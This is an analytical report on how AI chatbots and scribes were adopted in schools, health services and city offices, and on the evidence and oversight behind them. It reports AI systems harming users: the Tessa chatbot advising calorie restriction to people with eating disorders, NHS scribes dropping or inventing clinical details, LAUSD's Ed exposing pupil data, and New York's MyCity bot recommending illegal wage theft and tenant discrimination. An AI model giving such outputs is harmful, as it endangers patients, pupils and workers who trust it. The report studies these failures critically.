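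Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the change in harm per use between two periods by dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in use. This works if the share of harms that gets reported stays the same, because it then cancels out. If incidents double while use quadruples, harm per use has halved, and they call the trend "mitigating". If both use and harm per use rise, they call it "escalating". If the evidence is too weak to establish even the order of magnitude, the analyst should call the trend unclassifiable rather than treat missing data as an absence of harm. The assumption about reporting is the weak point, because a widely covered lawsuit can send journalists looking for similar cases and change the share reported.

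The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. The researchers searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries describe many cases, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users, so the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were safety tests, in which no user was in danger.

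The OECD's incident monitor now has an entry for the July audit of Google Search. *Google Search AI Features Pose Harm to Children, Report Finds* (2026), which is not an official OECD statement, justifies the listing by stating that use of the system directly led to harm. The audit documented replies to adult testers using children's accounts. Real children may well have received similar replies, but the audit did not count any. If more auditors test chatbots next year, the monitor could record more incidents even if the products improve.

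Incident databases that rely on press reports favour sudden, dramatic events and those covered in English. A suicide may reach a newspaper, while a class that slowly learns less because its chatbot supplies the answers probably won't. The databases are still useful for showing that a kind of harm can happen, and they give a minimum count of how often it has.

An institution that keeps its own logs can estimate how often errors occur, rather than only the minimum number. If Stanford's staff had reported ten serious errors in ChatEHR's first three months, the hospital could have divided that number by 23,000 sessions to get a rate of reported errors. It would still have had to estimate how many errors went unreported, for instance by having clinicians check a random sample of sessions.

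## Case histories from schools

Surveys and incident counts do not preserve the order of events, which is needed to work out how long pupils used a product before anyone vouched for it. Journalists have followed a few cases in American schools closely enough to reconstruct that order. The cases involve the country's two largest school districts and one of its largest technology companies, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually happens.

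### "Ed" in Los Angeles

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, hired a Boston company called AllHere to build a chatbot named Ed. Pupils and parents could ask it about grades, tests and attendance, and the district also wanted it to recommend work suited to each child. Until then, AllHere had mainly sold a text-messaging service that nudged families about absences.

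| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 January 2023 | Date of a planned meeting between senior district staff and AllHere's chief executive |
| 1 July 2023 | A contract worth up to $6.2 million begins |
| 20 March 2024 | The district launches Ed |
| Late spring 2024 | A former AllHere engineer warns the district about its handling of pupils' data |
| 14 June 2024 | AllHere furloughs most of its staff, and the district, by its own account, switches Ed off |
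| September 2024 | AllHere files for bankruptcy |
| 19 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors announce fraud charges against AllHere's founder |
| 25 February 2026 | The FBI searches the superintendent's home and office |
| 21 June 2026 | The superintendent resigns |

It is unclear how many pupils used Ed. At the launch, the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said it would be available immediately to 55,000 pupils in 101 schools. Keierleber and Moore (2026) report in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that the rollout later shrank to a small number of schools, each with a sample of pupils and parents.

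The end date is uncertain too. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) gives the district's date as 14 June, 86 days after the launch. But on 20 June AllHere's chief technology officer wrote that he was staying on to prevent interruptions to the service. The 74, an education news site, asked the district for documents showing when it had disabled Ed and got no response.

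The public record contains little about what the district checked before the launch. The contract required AllHere to follow the district's security policies and to provide a chatbot that would discourage families from typing in sensitive details, but these terms were promises rather than test results. In September 2024, The 74 requested the documents on how the district had judged AllHere's qualifications. Seventeen months later, the district asked whether the news outlet still wanted them. The district may have checked carefully, but it had not shown those checks to anyone outside.

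Chris Whiteley, an engineering director whom AllHere had laid off in April 2024, believed the checks were inadequate. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports his claims that Ed put pupils' personal details into every prompt, even when they were irrelevant, and sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad. He also said Ed answered the single word "Hello" with a pupil's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley later added that when a parent asked about one child, Ed processed data about all the children in the household (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*).

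Losing his job may have biased Whiteley's account, but he also gave The 74 source code that showed prompts going to foreign servers. The district replied that AllHere was not allowed to store pupils' data outside the country, which does not answer the complaint because it was about processing. However, a district official told the Los Angeles Times that conduct of the kind Whiteley described would break the contract. Whiteley said neither the district nor its inspector general had replied to his warnings. The inspector general's staff interviewed him the day after The 74 published them.

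Some of these problems would have been much easier to find than others. If Whiteley is right, a tester who typed "Hello" before the launch would have seen the pupil's record appear on the screen. Someone would have needed access to the code or the logs to discover that a sibling's data was also being processed, and a district has to secure that access in its contract.

Ed's safety also depended on human moderators whom AllHere employed to oversee the chatbot. The district lost this safeguard when the company ran out of money. The district said it was unaware of any problems until the day AllHere furloughed its staff, so it had little time to arrange a replacement. It said it would restore Ed only when it had human oversight again.

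The later criminal case concerns money, not the chatbot's safety. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) accuses AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, of deceiving investors about the company's finances. She pleaded not guilty, and Keierleber and Moore found in March 2026 that her court file had shown no activity since September 2025.

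The consultant who called the January 2023 meeting was a friend of Carvalho's. It isn't known whether the meeting took place. Carvalho has said he had no role in choosing AllHere, and he denies any wrongdoing. He had not faced any charges when he resigned, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026) in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*.

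The district has since released letters in which the school board accused Carvalho of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinners while the district was choosing a supplier, as Dale reports in *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned*. His lawyers said that the district's earlier inquiries had cleared him of misconduct. Federal authorities have not publicly connected their searches to AllHere.

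None of this shows whether Ed protected pupils' data. In July 2024 Carvalho promised that a task force of outside experts would examine what went wrong, which he expected to take about three months. By March 2026 the task force had shared no findings, and the inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 did not mention AllHere.

Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology at George Washington University, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that a district should test a tool with a small group and gather feedback before rolling it out. A pilot with 55,000 pupils, about a tenth of the enrolment Carvalho cited at the time, would have been too big for this purpose. The actual pilot may have been small enough, but it would have been useful only if someone recorded what those pupils and parents found.

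### Gemini in Google Classroom

Los Angeles commissioned Ed from a small company, so the district at least chose when to launch it. Gemini reached schools through software they already used. More than 150 million pupils and teachers use Google Classroom, where teachers set and collect work.

*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google announced the change in a blog post in June 2026 and opened Gemini in Classroom to pupils of all ages in August. Previously, only students aged 18 and over could use it there. A new tab lets pupils turn course materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, ask for help with maths or writing, and generate images.

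The tab appears only in districts that had already given pupils access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. If a district had switched Gemini off for pupils, Gemini stays off. Google argues that the June announcement gave schools time to prepare and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. It also says the tab keeps pupils' work grounded in their course materials and draws on effective teaching practices and online safety measures.

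Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media objects that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, says staff normally have time to weigh a new feature before they adopt it, but this time districts had to decide almost immediately.

Torney's description doesn't fit the districts that had refused Gemini, because Google left their settings alone, but it fits the others better. A district might have allowed the Gemini app for a few supervised projects without judging whether an eight-year-old should have the chatbot next to every homework task. Google treated permission for one use as permission for another and left the district to notice the difference.

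The notice period also gave districts less usable time than it seems, because American schools are mostly closed between June and August. A district's technology office can change a setting in July, but it can't try the product with a class. Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story, not from Google or his district.

Martin said that Gemini was turned off at Plymouth because most teachers hadn't been trained in it. But a photograph with Jiang's article shows pupils there using the Gemini app for the first time on 28 August, with a teacher supervising. The school may have changed its settings that week, or Martin may have meant only the Classroom tab. Anyone trying to record when pupils started using Gemini would have to ask more than one person.

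When pupils got access, the outside evidence included Common Sense Media's high-risk rating of the school version of Gemini, published that January. Google also had encouraging results from a trial of its LearnLM tutor, but the pupils were aged 13 to 15, and a human tutor checked every message before they saw it. The trial therefore can't show how well a younger child does using the tab alone.

Other companies had chosen more restrictive settings by the start of September 2026.

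| Company | Pupils' access | What a school has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini at all ages, in districts that already allowed it | Switch it off if unwanted |
| Microsoft | Copilot from age 13 | Switch it on if wanted |
| OpenAI | A teen version of ChatGPT, on personal accounts only | Nothing, as the district doesn't manage these accounts |
| Anthropic | None, as minors may not use Claude | Decide only about its classroom product for teachers |

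Microsoft's setting keeps pupils from using Copilot at school until an administrator allows it, but it doesn't make the administrator's decision better informed. An administrator who turns Copilot on for 13-year-olds without testing it creates the same lag as one who leaves Gemini on. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes pupils, so any pupil who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork does so where the school controls no settings and has no logs. Martin said that nearly all his pupils could already use AI on their phones.

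### New York and Los Angeles change course

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City did so in January 2023. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, both were moving towards allowing AI by that August. In March 2026 New York proposed a traffic-light system that put almost all uses by pupils in the yellow category, which left the decision to each teacher.

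Some parents wanted more than rules for reducing harm. Kelly Clancy, founder of Parents for AI Caution, told the Brooklyn Eagle (2026) that the city should bear the "burden of proof" for showing that AI was better for children than a traditional classroom. After an intense backlash, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September, New York and Los Angeles announced much tighter rules within hours of each other.

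| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade (age 13–14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What the rule stops | All software in which pupils use generative AI | Generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets |
| What pupils can still use | Tools for disabilities, for learning English and for career courses | AI on a personal device, unless signed in to a district profile |
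| Previous rule for pupils | No comprehensive policy | Approved tools from age 13, after a lesson on digital citizenship |
| Duration | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |

*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) bans companion chatbots in every grade and allows five pilot programmes in high schools, for at most 50,000 pupils. The programmes include Quill, which supports close reading, and Edia, which coaches pupils through maths problems. A trained teacher must supervise all use. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that none of the five is a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude. However, a program that coaches pupils step by step raises many of the same questions about safety and learning.

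Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or make decisions about pupils. New York makes exceptions for disabled pupils partly because the law requires the city to provide any technology that a pupil's individual education plan calls for.

The transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026) shows how much AI New York's schools were using before the city set its new standards. The city is withdrawing or disabling the AI components of more than 38 previously allowed programs that don't meet those standards, including Amira, a reading tutor. If a supplier can't switch off the AI in its product, the city will remove the whole product. A council member said that in the previous year he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs.

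A journalist at the press conference said that earlier in the summer the city had no list of the AI products in its schools. Mamdani replied that the city had now catalogued those it would discontinue and the five it would allow. New York could not have worked out its coverage without such a list.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary and middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The main school trials broadly fit his description, because the Turkish experiment involved high-school pupils and Google ran the LearnLM trial. But the lack of independent evidence of benefit does not show that AI harms younger pupils. In Turkey, a plain chatbot reduced what pupils learned, while a version that gave hints did not. If younger children respond the same way, a rule that distinguished between products would make more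 sense than one based only on grade.

A spokesperson for the Los Angeles school district told K-12 Dive that restrictions on students' use of AI would remain while the district reviewed how classes use AI and what safeguards it needs. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the announcement surprised even school board members. A board committee is due to make recommendations by the end of the school year.

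New York's own checks are still incomplete. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, every tool must pass a review of data privacy and security. The review doesn't cover bias or teaching effectiveness, though the city has promised to expand its capacity to evaluate both. When the city announced the pilots, it was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" for them, although Samuels had promised monitoring from the first day.

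An advisory group of parents, teachers, pupils and experts must deliver its recommendations in April 2027, about seven months after the school year starts. By then the pilots may have produced some evidence about teenagers, but they can't produce any about the children under the moratorium. New York can't test a reading tutor on six-year-olds, for example, while it bars them from using one. Evidence about younger pupils will have to come from elsewhere or from a small trial that the city exempts from the moratorium.

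A coalition of teachers, pupils and parents thinks New York did too little. It had asked for a complete two-year moratorium, and it objects to the pilots and to the lack of metrics for evaluating tools. The complaint about metrics is well founded as long as the evaluation plan remains unfinished. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, argued that the rules should also protect high-school pupils, because teenagers may turn to chatbots as a form of free therapy.

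Others worry about what pupils will lose. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for children with special needs and English learners, and that schools shouldn't throw it out (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*). New York's exceptions largely meet this objection, though a child who struggles with reading but has no formal plan could still lose a useful tool.

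Enforcement may be harder. Los Angeles uses a web filter to block sites and apps categorised as AI tools, but such a filter may let through the AI summaries in Google's search results. New York has the same difficulty because its ban covers all software in which pupils use generative AI.

Restrictions might also push technology companies to remove their most problematic features, according to an argument reported by Education Week (2026). This is plausible for suppliers of school software, who may not want to lose a district with 900,000 pupils, but less likely to work on a company whose search page serves the whole public. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, supports turning off the worst features but would rather let schools or communities decide than have one rule for a whole district.

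### England's product standards

England has set requirements for products rather than age limits for pupils. The Department for Education published its safety standards for generative AI on 22 January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT was released. It revised them on 19 January 2026, adding standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

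The standards apply to developers and to the suppliers that sell to schools and colleges. The department presents them as guidance that schools can also use to judge whether a product is safe. In its summary of the standards, the department doesn't name anyone who checks that products comply. In practice, a school may have only a supplier's declaration and whatever testing it can do itself to rely on.

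California offers no more protection in this respect. When Keierleber asked about Ed, the state education department said that it does not directly oversee AI programs in schools and has no authority to decide which ones a district may use.

The revision added the risks most specific to chatbots. Any school software can leak data, but a chatbot can also do a pupil's thinking for them, keep a lonely child talking or respond badly to a mention of self-harm. A supplier that assessed its product in spring 2025 could truthfully say that it met the standards without ever having considered the product's effects on mental health. Pupils might then have used the product for most of a year before the standards covered those effects.

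The department could have raised at least one of these matters in the first edition. Six months earlier, in July 2024, a working paper on the Turkish experiment had shown that a chatbot that does pupils' thinking can leave them knowing less. The paper appeared about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and the standard on cognitive development followed 18 months later. The department had less evidence on mental health, because Common Sense Media's findings on long conversations appeared only in 2025, and the revision followed within about a year.

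Standards written after products are in use can address problems that nobody would have predicted, but each revision leaves older approvals out of date, even if the product hasn't changed. A declaration can therefore be based on an old edition of the standards, just as a test can be based on an old version of the model. A head teacher who receives a declaration should ask which edition of the standards the supplier used and which version of the product it assessed.

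### Policy duties and national rollouts

Ohio has placed its duty on school districts instead of suppliers. Since summer 2026, the state has required every district to have a policy that states when teachers and pupils may use AI. This is needed because more than half of teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll reported by Axios said their school had given them no guidance on AI. But a district can comply without testing any products. A policy that allows "approved tools" would not by itself have settled what to do when Google added a chatbot to a tool the district had approved years before.

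Some governments have made nationwide plans. In December 2025 El Salvador announced that it would bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Kazakhstan's agreement with OpenAI covers about 165,000 educators, so pupils would normally encounter the chatbot through a teacher. The United Arab Emirates made AI a school subject from kindergarten upwards in 2025–26, but pupils can learn about AI without using a chatbot.

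These totals measure reach, not whether pupils are safe or learn more. A two-year rollout gives a government an unusual opportunity to find out. If it chose at random which schools went first, it could compare them with the schools still waiting, as long as it measured the same outcomes in both groups from the start.

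## Case histories from health services and offices

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had better evidence for its chatbot, Tessa, than most school districts have had for theirs. Tessa ran a programme that researchers had tested in a trial, but it still gave dieting advice to people seeking help with an eating disorder.

### Tessa

According to Gizmodo, X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, developed Tessa in 2018 with support from behavioural health researchers. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues designed it for women at risk of developing an eating disorder. Their 2022 paper, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describes Tessa as rule-based, meaning people wrote its replies in advance and rules determined which one it gave.

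The chatbot programme had eight conversations of about ten minutes each, condensed from an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* notes, in its review of earlier chatbots, that the programme reduced concerns about weight and body shape among at-risk American women with an average age of 21. It also showed some potential for preventing eating disorders.

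| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Tessa's development begins |
| January 2022 | Its designers publish an account of the problems they met in refining the rule-based version |
| By May 2023 | Tessa has AI features that the original design lacked |
| 29 May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, an activist, posts Tessa's weight-loss advice on Instagram |
| 30 May 2023 | NEDA takes Tessa offline |

Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice* reports that the chatbot Tessa told Maxwell to count calories and eat far fewer than she burned. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) attributes the advice to the AI features added after the original design.

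Those features are why the trial no longer applied. A clinician can read every reply in a rule-based program before any user sees it, and a trial can then test whether that fixed set of replies helps. A generative feature writes new replies that the clinician has not read and the trial has not tested. The trial remained good evidence for the eight scripted conversations, but not for what Tessa would write when someone asked how to lose weight. Counting releases would understate this version gap, because the update had changed what kind of program Tessa was.

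The users may have changed too. The trial involved women at risk of an eating disorder, whereas a charity's website also attracts people who already have one. NEDA had announced that it would lay off its helpline's human staff, so some people who would once have phoned might now try the chatbot. A programme that prevents an illness may not suit people who already have it.

NEDA seems not to have known that its evidence was out of date. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, said that the agreement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming", according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. If so, the contract failed to prevent the change. The charity could have tested for this by asking the live chatbot for weight-loss advice after every update.

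The charity also suggested that "bad actors" had tricked Tessa. This is hard to reconcile with the experience of Alexis Conason, a psychologist who tried the chatbot before NEDA withdrew it and received the same kind of advice as Maxwell.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm, and cites an early conversation as evidence. A user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. A purely scripted chatbot can also make this mistake by picking the wrong line, but it can't recommend a calorie target that nobody wrote into the script. The early failure was a reason to be careful with the original version, and the later calorie advice was a new kind of failure.

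According to The Washington Times (2023), Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such replies before. The figure does not show how many users received dieting advice. Only NEDA or Cass could have counted them from the logs.

### How scribes spread through the English NHS

One charity could switch off Tessa, a single product, in a day. Ambient scribes, by contrast, entered England's health service through many separate GP surgeries and hospital departments, and national bodies have been trying to catch up since.

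| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | NHS England publishes its first guidance on scribes |
| 9 June 2025 | NHS England warns that clinicians are widely using non-compliant products |
| 16 January 2026 | A national registry opens with 19 suppliers, which certify themselves |
| 29 July 2026 | The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, explains which scribes are medical devices |
| 6 August 2026 | The national safety investigator, HSSIB, announces an inquiry into scribes in hospitals |
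| 31 August 2026 | The Guardian reports errors collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog |

In its first guidance on ambient voice technology, NHS England told organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and complete a safety assessment and a data protection assessment, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Six weeks later, NHS England's chief clinical information officer wrote that some non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", in a letter quoted by Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Use is unlikely to have become that widespread in six weeks, so many clinicians had probably started before any national guidance existed.

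According to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), the letter made the local hospital trust, the GP practice or the individual clinician liable for a non-compliant scribe. The letter did not report that the products were inaccurate. Whether a supplier had completed the paperwork does not show how good its scribe was.

The best early evidence on GPs' use of scribes comes from an online survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, two months after the warning. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 14% were using a scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. Of those already using one, 86% used Heidi Health, so a fault in that product could have affected most of them at once. By 2026, about 40% of UK GPs said they had used a scribe, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. That figure may include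 GPs who tried one and stopped, so the rise in current use from 14% is probably smaller than it looks.

In the 2025 survey, 80% of the GPs who used scribes said they spent less time on documentation, and 55% thought the notes were better than standard ones. But 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. These figures reflect the opinions of 141 people who chose to respond. They don't show how many errors remained after GPs checked the notes, or how many GPs would have made writing the notes themselves.

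Some errors did survive. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of Healthwatch England's cases. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had it. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

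Each of these notes would have looked normal to someone who had not been in the room or had forgotten the details. The usual safeguard is for a clinician to read the draft before approving it, but a reader notices a strange sentence more easily than a missing word. Patients noticed some of the errors, but a hospital can't rely on this, since many patients never see their notes or wouldn't know what "null" meant.

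### What the NHS had measured

When NHS England launched the registry, it promoted scribes with results from a study it had sponsored at nine NHS sites in London. *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (NHS England, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians spent 23.5% more of their time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

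These are useful results, and a clinician with more time might make fewer mistakes elsewhere. However, none of the published headline figures is an error rate. A department could see 13.4% more patients per shift while sending some of them home with letters that name the wrong drug. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a similar objection from the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, that people know something about how much time is saved but very little about what that time makes possible.

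Healthwatch England began its own research after patients told local branches about errors in their records. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and invited people to describe their experiences. The poll was nationally representative, but the error cases came from people who volunteered their stories, so those cases can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

Official incident reports are even less informative. The MHRA received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card system in a 12-month period, according to Patient Safety Learning. They concerned patients' consent, wrong information and failures to save files. By comparison, 20 respondents to the GP survey said they had seen errors with significant or critical implications. Some of those GPs would have corrected the error before it did harm, but the difference still suggests that very few problems reach the regulator.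 Experts said this was because clinicians lacked time and many organisations did not know about the reporting system.

HSSIB gave similar reasons for its investigation. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes HSSIB's finding that adoption is accelerating "while the safety implications are not fully understood". HSSIB also found that national work had focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients, and that the routes for reporting AI incidents were immature. It expects to publish its report in summer 2027, more than two years after the first guidance.

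### Two safety cases for one scribe

The two safety cases that the NHS requires should, in principle, have caught many of these problems before use. The standards behind them are based on the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and Oskrochi and colleagues describe these standards as links in a chain.

Under DCB0129, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, estimates how serious each hazard is and reduces the risk. It must revisit this work when it changes the product or learns of an incident. Under DCB0160, the hospital examines the risks of using the product in its own setting, including during updates and when it stops using it.

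The "null" error shows why both are needed. As part of its DCB0129 work, a supplier could list dropped negatives as a hazard and design the scribe to highlight every "no", "not" and "null" in the recording. The hospital would then have to find out whether its doctors look at the highlighting in a busy clinic, and whether a letter can go to the patient before anyone has read it, because the supplier can't answer those questions for every hospital.

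In the freedom of information study by Oskrochi and colleagues, most deployments had no safety case on record from either the manufacturer or the organisation, while 8.7% had only the manufacturer's and 4.6% had only the organisation's. The percentages come from slightly different groups of organisations. In their written replies, some organisations explained how this happens. One did not ask for the manufacturer's safety case when it bought software, because it assumed suppliers would provide one. Another had started its clinical safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new or upgraded systems.

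Compliance is possible, at least for an organisation of moderate size. Thirteen organisations reported having both safety cases for every tool they used, including one with 50 tools. However, the researchers did not check the quality of the safety cases, and they mention examples that organisations had copied from elsewhere or never updated.

The study grouped all digital tools together, so it can't show what share of scribes were compliant. It also left out general practice, where many of the clinicians using scribes work. Three of the four researchers have ties to digital health companies, including two who provide clinical safety services. Those two might get more work from stricter enforcement, but the counts came from the NHS organisations themselves.

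A shortage of qualified people explains part of the gap. NHS organisations had an average of 1.1 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*. The average organisation in the freedom of information study reported about 83 tools, so each full-time officer would be responsible for roughly 75. If each assessment took two weeks, one officer would need about three years to assess them all, not counting reassessments after updates. Oskrochi and colleagues also report that officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training.

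GP practices have even less capacity. In its advice on the June 2025 warning, SSLMCs, the body for local medical committees in Surrey and Sussex, told practices that it was unrealistic for each of them to appoint a safety officer. It suggested that the local NHS board fund one to serve several practices, but said many boards could not yet give consistent help. Practices without that help were still responsible for completing the assessment, even if nobody was available to do it.

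In August 2026, BMJ Group reported an analysis that found the NHS does not routinely monitor or enforce compliance with the two standards. HSSIB's investigation of electronic prescribing, summarised in *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*, had already found unjustified variation in how hospitals complied and too little national oversight. Weak enforcement of the standards therefore predates the problem with scribes and extends to other software, although scribes have spread unusually fast.

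### A change in the rules

The June 2025 warning had also required any scribe that summarises consultations to have at least Class I status as a medical device. In July 2026, however, the regulator's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 2026) explained that a scribe is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment.

| Scribe's function or marketing | Medical device? |
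|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the consultation | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary for a clinician to edit | No |
| Offers "insights" that include possible diagnoses | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

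Stanciuc's article states that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a device, which goes further than the guidance. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device, whatever its manufacturer calls it. The MHRA also warns that a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help if the advertising implies the opposite.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that two similar products could face different rules because of how their makers describe them. The guidance includes two products with identical functions and different marketing. The college also argues that summarising involves judgement, because the software decides which parts of a conversation are important enough to keep. This seems right, since a summary that omits chest pain can affect a diagnosis as much as a bad suggestion can, and a doctor who reads the summary later will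 have no suggestion to question.

The practical loss is smaller than it appears from the dispute, because Class I was a weak check. Only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body, so the manufacturer of a Class I scribe largely assessed the safety of its own product. Still, the change means that a scribe NHS England would have considered non-compliant in June 2025 for lack of Class I status could meet the device rules in August 2026 with the same software and no new evidence of safety.

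The duty to complete the two safety cases did not change. By July, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* had grown to 30 suppliers. NHS England also announced national support for adoption, beginning with outpatient clinics, and a centre of excellence to improve the evidence. In mid-November 2026, Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* still described the effect of scribes on cost and safety as "not well understood". At the end of 2026, the NHS is expanding the use of scribes while its own investigator studies whether they are safe.

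### Which hospital chatbots the American rule leaves out

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on who receives its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, restated its position on decision-support software in January 2026. By law, software that only supports a hospital's administration isn't a device. Software that advises on a patient's care can also be exempt, but only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as the patient's record. Its recommendations must be for a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for them independently rather than rely mainly on the software.

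Chatbots that only book appointments and scribes that only draft notes fall outside the FDA's control. A chatbot that suggests treatments to doctors can too, if it shows its reasons. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. A chatbot that tells patients what illness they might have cannot use this exemption, because its advice doesn't go to a professional.

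The rule makes sense if the doctor checks the reasoning. Language models make this harder because they can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and a doctor who has time to check every explanation may not need the chatbot. Since the FDA doesn't review exempt products first, an exemption isn't evidence that a product is safe, and the hospital has to judge that itself.

The national survey of American hospitals did not define patient-facing chatbots, so it can't show how many handle only administrative tasks and how many give medical advice. A hospital might also let an administrative chatbot give medical advice by accident, for example by allowing an appointment chatbot to answer "Is this rash serious enough for me to come in?"

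### New York's business chatbot

Government offices can usually choose what a chatbot is for. In 2023 New York City launched the MyCity chatbot for a demanding task, answering business owners' questions about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform.

In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY questioned New York City's chatbot and found that it recommended breaking the law. It told business owners they could take part of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*.

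These errors were much easier to find than most errors scribes make, because the law already contained the right answers and the city employed people who knew the law. Before the launch, staff could have written a hundred common questions, had lawyers mark the replies, and repeated the test after each update. The reporters ran a similar test without special access.

New York City officials knew the risk of chatbot errors. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recording of a panel discussion with Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services. Kim mentioned that Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds, which led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. At the same event, Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the city's chatbot, praised the city for always asking "How do we get to yes?" and for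 not letting concerns slow the project down.

The city kept the chatbot online after the findings. Eric Adams, then mayor, defended it and predicted that improvements would make it the best of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s ‘functionally unusable’ business*. There is a case for improving a public service while people use it, especially if most of its answers are right. But business owners could have been penalized for following the city's own advice, and workers could have lost their tips.

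A budget dispute led to the chatbot's shutdown. In late January 2026, while explaining a $12 billion gap in the city's finances, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, cited the chatbot as an example of waste and called it "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). He put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that building the foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000 and that the mayor's office had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE later described it as discontinued.

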